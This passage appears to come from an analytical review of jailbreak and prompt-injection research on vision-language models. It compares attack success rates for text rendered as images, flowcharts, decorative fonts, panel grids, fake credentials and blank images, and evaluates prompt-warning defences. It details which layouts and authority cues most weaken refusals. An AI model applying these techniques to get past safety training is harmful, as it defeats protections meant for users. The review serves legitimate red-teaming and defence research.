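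The nine visual changes give a somewhat better test, because they reduce success in different ways. Seven of the eight correlations were statistically significant, ranging from −0.72 to −0.99. The exception was GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, at −0.63 (p = 0.052). That result and the one for Qwen3-VL with JinaCLIP (p = 0.020) contradict the paper's conclusion that every result under these changes has p < 0.01.

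Individual predictions can be far off even when the correlation is strong. In JinaCLIP's embeddings, the 30° rotation was closer to the typed text (1.150) than moderate blur was (1.162), yet rotation halved Mistral's attack success rate and moderate blur lowered it by only one point. Random noise gave the smallest distance (1.078), below the plain images (1.110), but did not increase success against any model.

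### Distance across attack types

Distance also doesn't predict which kinds of prompts have a higher ASR. The table gives the average JinaCLIP distance and the image ASR at 20 pixels for the four sources of prompts. GPTFuzz varies existing jailbreak templates, and TAP uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly.

| Prompt type | Distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
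|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 1.07 | 0.0% | 12.9% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| GCG | 1.09 | 4.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| TAP | 1.12 | 38.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.13 | 2.2% | 21.0% | 73.7% | 37.5% |

GPTFuzz prompts had the smallest distance but the lowest ASR against GPT-4o and Mistral, and both types with the larger distances outperformed them against Claude, so a smaller distance doesn't always mean more success. GPTFuzz accounts for only 62 prompts, so its rates are rough, but the difference between 0.0% and 38.4% for GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. The wording of the prompt evidently matters a lot, and the distance between a text and its own image doesn't measure that.

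This limits the blog post's main proposed use, which is to flag risky images with little computation before they reach a model. A filter has to classify each new image individually, whereas the correlations compare averages over 1,000 prompts. The distances of individual images also overlap considerably between font sizes. From 12 to 28 pixels, the average JinaCLIP distance fell by 0.065, while the standard deviation among prompts at a single size was about 0.05.

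A filter would also need the original text to calculate the distance, so it would first have to extract the writing from the image, and could then check the words directly. The experiment measured the distance from each image to its own text, so it did not test the blog post's suggestion that images close to known attacks are more dangerous. It also included no harmless images, and a clearly printed recipe would presumably be close to its own text too. A small distance may therefore indicate that writing is readable, but not whether it is harmful.

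### Distance and legibility

The simplest explanation for the correlations is that distance mostly measures legibility. Tiny type and heavy blur stop both models from reading the words in an image, so the embedding model can't place the image near the text and the target model can't comply with the request.

In a second blog post, Balakrishnan and colleagues looked more closely at why degraded images fail. They chose 50 prompts that had worked against both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed against both as degraded images. With 6-pixel type, GPT-4o failed to read the prompt in 35 of the 50 cases and refused in 10. With heavy blur, Claude returned an empty reply in 39 of the 50 cases, which they attribute to Claude being unable to process the image.

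Legibility was a smaller part of the problem when the text was rotated by 90°. GPT-4o refused 28 of the 50 prompts and failed to read 12, while Claude refused 27 and returned 13 empty replies. A refusal suggests that the model recognised at least part of the request, and both models had answered the same prompts when they were typed. Difficulty in reading therefore cannot be the only reason typed text has an advantage over images, at least in these two models.

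The rotated results also show that a stable ASR is poor evidence that a model reads the text equally well. At 90°, GPT-4o's ASR was 4.8%, close to its 6.0% for upright text, but it failed to read about a quarter of the selected prompts. If a model refuses nearly every prompt it can read, failing to read some of them hardly changes its ASR.

These categories are less reliable than transcriptions. Balakrishnan and colleagues sorted the replies by content and did not ask the models to copy the text. An empty reply could also come from a refusal or a technical fault. Because they selected prompts that had already failed as images, the proportions do not describe all 1,000 prompts.

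Balakrishnan and colleagues also altered the images to reduce the distance. For GPT-4o with 6-pixel text, reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded, which fits the idea that distance mainly reflects legibility. Claude's refusals of rotated text, however, fell from 27 to 19. They conclude that such alterations can weaken refusals as well as make text readable again. Some of the drop in Claude's refusals could instead come from replies in which the model misread the request, and changing an image can affect a model in ways unrelated to the measured distance.

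Asking the target model to transcribe harmless text in the same style would be a more direct way than distance to predict whether a rendering will get through. If distance still predicted success among images that the model had transcribed perfectly, it would be measuring more than legibility. Neither the paper nor the blog posts report that test. All of the images use one ordinary typeface, so they don't show the effect of decorative fonts, which the next section covers.

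### Planted instructions in current agents

Prompt injection needs separate measurements, but few developers publish them. The news site VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that, as of mid-2026, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. It found that OpenAI reported them only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and that Google reported none. None of these categories covers instructions in images separately.

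The closest published figures are for agents that work from screenshots. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cisco tested, Anthropic reported an ASR of 13.8% in browser use without extra safeguards and 1.9% with its improved safeguards. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt to the model's responses. These rates are not comparable with Claude's roughly 18% on Cisco's readable images, because the attacks, aims and scoring all differ.

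Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was much more vulnerable to attack on a graphical desktop than in a coding environment. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on the desktop without safeguards, while no attacks worked in the coding test. After 200 attempts, the desktop figure reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because 200 independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would almost certainly include at least one success.

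The same pattern appears in one test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for the model includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 planted attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time on graphical desktops, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use. The overall rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

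With a different attacker, attacks succeeded more often in coding than on the desktop, the reverse of the earlier result. When Gray Swan used an automated system trained on the test scenarios, 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Fable 5.1 on the desktop, compared with 9.26% in coding. This is partly because Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the answered coding requests but 10% of those on the desktop. The difference between environments is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous images are.

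In Anthropic's browser test, the model encountered each attack through a screenshot or by reading the page's text. Without injection safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (2.64%), and with the strongest safeguards none did. Of the 29 successes, 21 came in sessions that had switched to an older model. Those sessions made up about 16% of the total, so attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of them and 0.9% of the rest. Reporting results separately for screenshots and page text, with the same instruction in both, would show whether the image makes an agent easier to mislead.

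## Lists, flowcharts and fonts in jailbreak tests

Cisco's tests changed the look of plain lines of text. Attackers can also arrange a request as a list or a flowchart, or set it in a decorative font. A test has to keep the words the same to measure the effect of the arrangement alone, but most published comparisons do so only partly.

### FigStep and its retest

FigStep, an early typographic jailbreak, presents a harmful request as list-like text in an image. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) tested FigStep with 500 questions on six open-weight models from 2023. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions. People judged the replies, and a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked.

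Part of that gain is unrelated to refusals, because CogVLM, whose ASR rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, had often met typed questions by replying that the image contained no information. Without CogVLM, the average gain falls from 37.7 points to 29.5.

On 50 of the questions, Gong and colleagues also gave three models the same words as typed text and as a FigStep image with a typed instruction. The ASR rose from 60% with text to 92% with images in LLaVA-1.5, from 30% to 90% in MiniGPT-4, and from 0% to 82% in CogVLM. They conclude that safety training had covered the language model's text input but not its visual input. When they plotted the models' internal vectors in two dimensions, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups as typed text but overlapped as images. The plots fit this explanation, but reducing long vectors to two dimensions can hide differences that a model still uses.

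Putting a request in an image was not enough by itself. When the image showed the original question instead of the list-like version, the ASR was 0% for LLaVA-1.5, 26% for MiniGPT-4 and 4% for CogVLM. The typed instruction also changed, so the list format may not fully explain the difference.

Several later models resist FigStep almost completely. *FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retested it with 50 requests on seven models from 2024, using GPT-4o as the judge. The ASR was 62% on LLaVA-Next, 36% on Qwen2-VL and 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL-2.5.

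Gong and colleagues had found an ASR of 48% on GPT-4o. Their questions were probably less likely to trigger a refusal, since GPT-4o's baseline ASR on them was 28%, compared with 0% for the typed requests in the retest. Their use of five attempts per question and human judges may also have raised their ASR.

More recent open-weight models fall between these extremes. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, measured FigStep's ASR at 28.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 17.5% on Kimi-VL, 15.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.5% on Qwen3-VL-30B.

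### The same request as text and as a flowchart

*FC-Attack* describes a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as a flowchart with short steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared it with typing the request alone and with typing both the request and the steps. Each request had three flowcharts, one running from top to bottom, one from left to right and one along an S-shaped path.

| Model | Typed request | Typed request and steps | Vertical flowchart | Any of three flowcharts |
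|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 76% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Next | 6% | 16% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 84% | 90% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0% | 6% | 68% | 90% |

Adding the steps as text raised the attack success rate (ASR) on Gemini by 34 points, so the content explains part of the flowchart's success. Moving everything into a flowchart added another 40 points. On Qwen2-VL, the typed steps had no effect, but the flowchart raised the ASR by a very large amount.

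Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' defences are weaker for images than for text. The results for the four models in the lower rows support this, but they don't show that boxes and arrows matter, because the study did not test images of the same words set as plain lines. FigStep did worse than flowcharts on the same requests, but its images don't supply the steps, so the two differ in content as well as layout.

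The GPT-4o results seem to contradict the Cisco tests, where Balakrishnan and colleagues found that typed requests succeeded far more often than images. But many of Cisco's prompts already contained jailbreak techniques that worked as text. The typed requests here were plain, and GPT-4o complied with none of them, so images could only do as well or better.

### Reading direction and number of steps

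Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of steps in each flowchart. These averages over the seven models come from their published results for each model.

| Steps shown | Vertical | Horizontal | S-shaped | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 35.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 45.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| All (up to 10) | 46.9% | 45.1% | 49.4% | 47.1% |

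Averaged over the four rows, the ASR was almost the same for vertical (43.4%), horizontal (43.6%) and S-shaped (43.3%) flowcharts.

Individual models varied more, but not consistently. With all the steps, InternVL-2.5 had an ASR of 82% for S-shaped flowcharts and 60% for horizontal ones. With five steps, S-shaped flowcharts had the lower ASR, at 68% versus 82%. With only 50 requests per flowchart type and dozens of possible comparisons, some gaps of this size will arise by chance.

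The number of steps had a clearer effect, with the average ASR rising by almost 12 points from one step to five. But extra steps also add harmful content, so this is only partly a test of layout. The average did not change beyond five steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long flowcharts may contain redundant information or strain the models' resolution limits. The second explanation is plausible because letters in a longer flowchart have fewer pixels after the image is shrunk, but they did not check this by asking the models to transcribe the text.

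### Counting success in any of three flowcharts

For its headline rates, *FC-Attack* counts a request as successful if any of its three flowcharts works. On GPT-4o, the vertical flowcharts succeeded for 4 of 50 requests (8%), the horizontal ones for 12 (24%) and the S-shaped ones for 7 (14%). That is 23 successes in 150 attempts (15.3%). Those successes covered 15 of the 50 requests, so the headline rate is 30%.

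If the three outcomes were independent, the expected combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.14) ≈ 40%

The actual rate is lower because some requests succeeded in more than one direction. It is still almost twice the average for a single flowchart, even though no flowchart became more effective.

This way of counting inflates some models' scores more than others. GPT-4o mini's rate rose only from 8% to 10%, because the three directions mostly succeeded on the same requests. LLaVA-Next's rate with one-step flowcharts rose from an average of 39% to 70%.

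A combined rate is reasonable for an attacker who can try three times, but comparing it with a single-attempt rate is misleading. On GPT-4o, vertical flowcharts scored 8%, below three of the five older attacks in the same comparison, which scored between 14% and 18%. S-shaped flowcharts, at 14%, did no better than those three, and only horizontal ones, at 24%, beat them all with a single attempt. FigStep's 82.5% has a similar problem. In a smaller test on MiniGPT-4, its ASR was about 60% with one attempt per question and 90% with five.

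### Decorative fonts

Zhang and colleagues also redrew the flowcharts in five decorative fonts that people find relatively hard to read. The peer-reviewed version of *FC-Attack* identifies the original font as Times New Roman. In all of these rates, an attack counts as successful if any of three flowcharts succeeds.

| Model | Original font | Range of five decorative fonts | Average of the five |
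|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 8% to 28% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 12% to 20% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 24% to 30% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 90% to 98% | 92.4% |
| LLaVA-Next | 92% | 86% to 94% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% | 88% to 96% | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract highlights Claude's rise from 4% to 28%, or from 2 successful requests to 14. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that model's increase. Even if both original successes failed in the new font, 14 requests would have changed to success and 2 to failure. If the font had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, or about 2% after allowing for the choice of the best of five fonts. All five fonts increased Claude's rate. The low starting rate was not due to chance either, since Claude's rate with the original font was also no more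 than 2% on shorter flowcharts.

There is little evidence of a general font effect in the other models. GPT-4o mini's rate rose with every font, but by at most 5 requests out of 50. GPT-4o's rate fell with three of the fonts and did not rise with any. The remaining four models were already at 90% or more, so their rates had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fonts matter especially for safer models, but the evidence for this comes largely from Claude.

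It is unclear why Claude refused less often. Sun and colleagues found that font choice can change how accurately models answer harmless questions. But misreading the text would normally make a jailbreak less likely to work, as happened with very small type. Claude may have misread a few alarming words and understood the rest. Having Claude transcribe harmless flowcharts in the same fonts would help to test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any such transcriptions.

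### Position and colour in Text-DJ

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and newer test in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*. Their attack, Text-DJ, spreads a harmful request indirectly across a grid of text panels that also contains unrelated material. They tested 750 requests on three Qwen3-VL models from 2025, changing one feature of the grid at a time.

| Version | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
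|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with relevant panels around the middle | 48.1% | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| Relevant panels first | 35.5% | 35.7% | 54.1% |
| Relevant panels last | 39.9% | 50.8% | 56.0% |
| Relevant panels in random places | 45.6% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| Red on white instead of random colours | 42.4% | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| Comic font | 44.8% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Lower resolution | 47.5% | 50.0% | 54.0% |

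With 750 requests per version, differences under about 5 points are within the margin of error for independent samples. Position clearly mattered for the two smaller models, which complied much less often when the relevant panels came first. It had no clear effect on the largest model. Chen and colleagues recommend placing the relevant panels late but not at the very end, but random placement worked about as well on all three models.

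Chen and colleagues also report that random colours make the attack more successful, and suggest that visual variety distracts the model. But random colours helped only against the 4B model, by 5.7 points, and fixed red text did slightly better against the 8B model. The random colours may also have had more contrast than the red text. They were required to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5, while pure red on white has a ratio of about 4.0 under the same web standard.

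The comic font, the lower resolution and the shape of the grid had no clear effect in any of the models. Across four grid arrangements, the ASR varied by 4.8 points for the 4B model and by less than 2 for the others.

Changing the content affected the ASR much more than any of these visual changes. When one panel stated the original request directly, the ASR was between 9% and 22%. Replacing the images with typed text also lowered the ASR, to 20.1%, 11.6% and 20.3%. The typed version put the relevant questions last, so the fairest comparison is with the images that did the same. Those images scored 39.9%, 50.8% and 56.0%, which is 20 to 39 points higher than the typed text.

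### Flowcharts in newer commercial models

Flowchart attacks also succeed against newer commercial models. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tried 1,100 of them on each of several models available by June 2026. The attack success rate was 71.4% on GPT-5.5, 67.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among open-weight models, it was 77.3% on Qwen3.6-27B and 18.9% on Gemma 4 26B.

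Claude's ASRs of 4% and 67.5% do not show a rise between versions, because *PHANTOM* uses a much broader set of requests and a different judge model. Gallivanone and colleagues warn that recent models often place some harmful material inside a longer, mostly harmless reply, and they treat their scores as relative. They also report no results for typed versions of the requests, so the results do not show how much the flowchart format contributed.

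Comparisons within *PHANTOM* are more informative. Flowchart attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, while another attack that also places writing in images succeeded 2.8% of the time. Gemma 4 26B showed the opposite pattern, at 18.9% for flowcharts and 96.1% for the other attack. A model's resistance to one kind of text image therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another, although these attacks differ in content as well as layout.

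### Adding a warning to the prompt

One defence that requires no retraining is to warn the model about harmful images. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes one such method, AdaShield, which adds an instruction to check both the image and the question, refuse if they are unsafe and otherwise answer normally. The fixed version always uses the same handwritten warning. In the adaptive version, a second language model prepares a set of warnings from examples of attacks, and the system chooses one that suits the input.

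Against the flowcharts, the adaptive version reduced the average ASR from 58.6% to 1.7%, and the fixed version reduced it to 6.9%. Two detectors, Llama Guard 3 Vision and JailGuard, reduced it only to about 51%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these detectors recognise harmful scenes better than harmful writing.

The warnings also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows how the adaptive version affected ASR and scores on MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about images.

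| Model | ASR | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% → 0% | 58.0 → 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 0% | 71.0 → 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 0% | 64.8 → 63.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% → 4% | 64.2 → 59.9 |
| LLaVA-Next | 92% → 0% | 38.8 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% → 6% | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% → 2% | 53.1 → 36.7 |

The average loss was 6.4 points, but models that lost more points did not always gain more protection. LLaVA-Next lost 2.1 points and gained almost complete protection, while GPT-4o mini lost 9 points to prevent 5 successful requests out of 50. InternVL-2.5's score on questions that need outside knowledge fell from 42.6 to 19.3, but its mathematics score fell only from 45.4 to 41.9. The model may have refused harmless questions or given less complete answers, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

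Other tests of similar warnings have had mixed results. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), unrelated to the earlier MMJailBench test, tried AdaShield against a different image attack on six older models. The average ASR fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the fixed version and to 2.0% with the adaptive one. But when Gong and colleagues told three models to check images for unsafe text, the ASR of a low-contrast version of FigStep hardly changed. It rose from 64% to 68% in LLaVA-1.5 and fell by 4 points in each of the other two. Those models may have been too weak to follow the warning, or the wording may have been less effective.

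In the newer Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL models, AdaShield reduced FigStep's ASR by between 41% and 46%, a much smaller proportion than in the flowchart test. Performance on ordinary tasks also fell less, by 1.1 to 1.3 points across a broad set. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues developed an alternative that first scores how risky an input looks. It leaves low-risk inputs alone, refuses high-risk ones and adds harmless examples to the prompt for those in between. This lowered FigStep's ASR to between 5.8% and 10.5% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most 0.6 points.

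Attackers can target the risk detector itself. In a separate test with harmful examples in the prompt, this defence lowered the ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7% to 25.6%. When attackers altered their inputs to fool the detector, the ASR rose to 46.8%.

A detector may also learn to flag any image of text. *SelfGuard* (2026) addresses this by drawing harmless questions in the same style as FigStep images and varying the font, size and colour in both the harmful and harmless images. Its detector still separated the two well, so it must have used more than the presence or style of the text.

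## Credentials, documents and scenes in jailbreak tests

An attacker might type a harmful request and attach a picture that could make it look legitimate, such as a fake permit, a staff badge or a photograph of a laboratory. Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench to measure how much such pictures matter compared with the wording of a request and the way it reaches the model.

### How MMJailBench combines its factors

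The benchmark, from August 2026, starts with 272 harmful aims in nine areas, including cyber abuse, economic harm and violence. It combines each aim with six framings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction:

272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases

The framings change the wording around the aim, for example by presenting it as fiction or academic analysis. The pictures show a dangerous scene, a work scenario, a person in a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. The instruction appears either as typed text or as writing in the image.

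Wang and colleagues ran every case on 16 models from 2025 and early 2026. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 also judged the replies, including its own, but in a comparison with human experts, the overall ASR based on its judgments differed from theirs by only 0.3 points.

### Any image or a relevant one

Every case in the main benchmark includes a picture that fits the request. To test the picture's effect, Wang and colleagues ran a separate ablation with no image and with three unrelated images.

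| Image | ASR | Change from no image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.77% | |
| Nature photograph | 35.49% | +0.72 |
| Random noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 |
| Work scenario | 44.87% | +10.10 |
| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 |
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 |

The three unrelated images raised the ASR by an average of 1.2 points, and the five relevant ones raised it by 10.2. On these averages, about 9 of the 10.2 points come from what the relevant images show, and the rest from including any image.

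Apparent authority explains only part of those 9 points. A dangerous scene, which grants no permission, raised the ASR by 8.45 points, about two-thirds as much as an authorisation document did. The ablation also did not test an unrelated document, such as a parking permit attached to a request about malware, so it cannot show whether a document works because it looks official or because it fits the request.

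The averages in the comparison with no image also appear to cover only four models, Step3-VL-10B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the five figures for relevant pictures exactly match the means of those models in the main results. Even among these four, Wang and colleagues describe a large gap between relevant and unrelated images for Step3 and Doubao, a smaller one for Gemma, and a relatively high ASR without any image for Claude.

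All four models also had their highest ASR with authorisation documents, but only eight of the full 16 did. Gemini 3 Flash had its lowest ASR of the five kinds of picture with documents, at 26.8%, compared with 34.6% for work scenarios. Averaged over all 16 models, ASR was 46.7% with documents and 45.3% with dangerous scenes. This 1.4-point gap is about a third of the gap in the ablation.

### Blank images and refusals

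A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

They summarise each setting by its refusal threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

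threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A lower threshold means more refusals overall. With typed requests alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives a threshold of −0.52. With the blank image, those rates rose to 96.8% and 74.1%, and the threshold fell to −1.25.

The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, for example, went from refusing 93.9% of harmful requests to refusing 69.6%. The shifts across all 22 settings average almost exactly zero, even though the typical shift was more than half as large as Qwen3-VL-2B's. An average across models, like the one in the MMJailBench ablation, could therefore show almost no effect even when a blank image strongly affects individual models.

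The content of an unrelated image made little difference. The shifts from an ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image. Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed the comparison, so longer input usually doesn't explain it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends mainly on the typed request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the disagreement is partly about which requests to count. Li and colleagues chose 472 harmful aims that models usually refuse as text, so refusals had little room to rise. A test with only harmful requests would have missed most of the change in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose refusals in the blank-image test rose from 96.9% to 98.5% for harmful requests and from 50.3% to 77.6% for harmless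 ones.

### Relevance and authority

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested relevance more directly. They used the same harmful instructions and generated scenes in both conditions, but in one they paired each scene with the wrong request. This kept the number of pictures, their level of detail and their origin the same.

Mismatched scenes, which were harmful scenes from other requests, lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 points. The other four models in the main test, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, showed no statistically significant change. The test could reliably detect only effects larger than about 6 to 10 points, so smaller ones may exist. Qwen may have refused more often because the scene added a second harmful topic rather than because the helpful context was missing. Harmless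 generated scenes would separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

Incidental details of an image can matter more than its relevance. On Gemma 3 4B, two versions of an attack image that differed in padding and borders had attack success rates of 60% and 41%. The comparison used only one reply per request, but the 19-point gap suggests that differences in success rate between images don't always come from what the images mean.

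The clearest evidence about authority comes from ordinary questions. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) showed models a worksheet question with two defensible answers. A student had filled in the answer the model preferred, and a card gave the other answer. Only the card's heading varied, and the prompt told the model to ignore all such annotations.

| Heading on the card | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
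|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Teacher review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Official answer key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% |

The figures are the share of replies that gave the card's answer, on the 45 questions for which all three models had a stable preference. Calling the card an official key raised this share by an average of 19.5 percentage points compared with the neutral heading. Since the wording, position and style of the answer stayed the same, the heading must have caused the change.

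The result shows that some models give extra weight to apparent authority even when told not to, which makes the authority explanation for MMJailBench more plausible. It does not show that an official heading weakens refusals, because these questions were harmless. An equivalent safety test would keep one document fixed and change only its heading, for example from "draft" to "approved".

### Typed instructions and instructions in images

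Across all 16 models, MMJailBench found a higher ASR for typed instructions than for instructions in images. The conditional attack success rate (CASR) leaves out cases in which the model misread the instruction or gave an irrelevant reply:

CASR = successes / (all cases − misunderstood cases)

| Delivery | Cases | Misunderstood | ASR | CASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 130,560 | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
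| In the image | 130,560 | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

Leaving out the misunderstood cases narrows the overall gap from 10.1 to 8.6 points, so misreading explains only about 15% of it. The gap appears in all 18 subcategories of harm, ranging from 5.8 to 12.5 points.

The advantage of typed instructions over instructions in images varies widely across models. The gap between the two was 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.8 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues published the size of each gap but not its direction. Across all 16 models, the gaps average 13.3 points in size, while the average advantage for typed instructions is 10.1 points. Given these averages, typed instructions must have done better in the three models with the largest gaps, and instructions in images must have done better in at least one other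 model. The three largest gaps account for about three-quarters of the overall difference, and typed instructions had an average advantage of only about 3 points in the remaining 13 models.

The pooled CASR could also hide a serious reading problem in one model. Across all models, about 5,400 image cases were misunderstood, and each model had 8,160 image cases. If most of the misunderstandings came from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, they could explain much of its 50-point gap while barely affecting the average. A separate CASR for each model would show whether this happened.

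Even for a single model, the gap between typed prompts and images depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no difference here, but in Cisco's test, typed prompts succeeded against it more than twice as often as images.

### Does framing matter most?

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing causes the largest variation in attack success rate (ASR). They compare factors by range, which is the highest ASR among a factor's options minus the lowest. Averaged over the 16 models, the least successful framing has an ASR of 23.0% and the most successful has 64.4%, a range of 41 points.

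Ranges tend to grow with the number of options, because each new option is another chance to find an extreme. Framing had six options, pictures five and delivery two. The problem is clearest for the harmful aims, whose range appears to compare the most and least successful of 272 individual aims. That range exceeds the range for framing in 14 of the 16 models, so by this measure the aim would usually matter more than the framing.

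A fairer measure is the average gap between two options picked at random, which does not automatically grow when a factor has more options. Calculated from the published averages over all models, it still puts framing first:

| Factor | Options | Range | Average gap between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 6 | 41.4 points | 20.8 points |
| Delivery | 2 | 10.1 points | 10.1 points |
| Kind of relevant picture | 5 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |

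The conclusion holds less well for individual models. Measured by range, delivery matters more than framing only in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Measured by average gap, it also matters more in Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and, by a very small margin, GPT-5.

The figures for pictures compare only relevant pictures with each other. In the four-model ablation, adding an authorisation document to a prompt with no image changed the ASR by 13 points. The same four models' ASR varied by 53 points across framings, so framing mattered more in this comparison too.

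For several models, the kind of relevant picture made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). ASR varied across the kinds by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5, 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.8 for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 refused nearly everything, so its ASR had little room to vary, but Grok's averaged 42.6% and could have varied more. GLM-4.6V had the largest range, at 11.3 points.

These results also depend on which framings the benchmark includes. All six present a harmful request in a particular way, and the benchmark has no plain version for comparison. One framing had an ASR below 1% on four models, which widens the range. Six milder rewordings would probably have made framing look less important.

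### The internal analysis of Gemma 3

To look for a cause of the authority effect, Wang and colleagues examined Gemma 3 12B's internal vectors just before it began to reply. They compared cases with authorisation documents to matched cases with dangerous scenes. The distance between the two sets of vectors grew in later layers, most sharply at layer 42.

Wang and colleagues then calculated the average direction from "danger" to "authority" on one group of cases and applied it to new cases. The new document cases lay further along this direction in every area of harm. At the same layer, the model also paid less attention to the visual tokens and to words describing the harm when given a document. They suggest that documents put the model into a different state, which makes it more likely to comply.

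The test on new cases shows that the direction is not just noise in the first group, but it may reflect the look of a document rather than authority. Permits contain printed text and look very different from pictures of dangerous scenes, so any network that processes images should separate the two. A comparison with harmless paperwork, such as restaurant menus, would help distinguish between these explanations.

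The analysis also doesn't show that the direction affects refusals. To test that, the researchers would have to change the model's vectors and see whether its replies changed. Zhang and colleagues did this for the blank image in Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured the average change that the image made to the vector at the last position before the reply, then added that change to 100 harmless requests with no image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. Subtracting the change from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64, while random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The blank image had raised refusals by 37, so the change at this one position accounts for about half of the effect.

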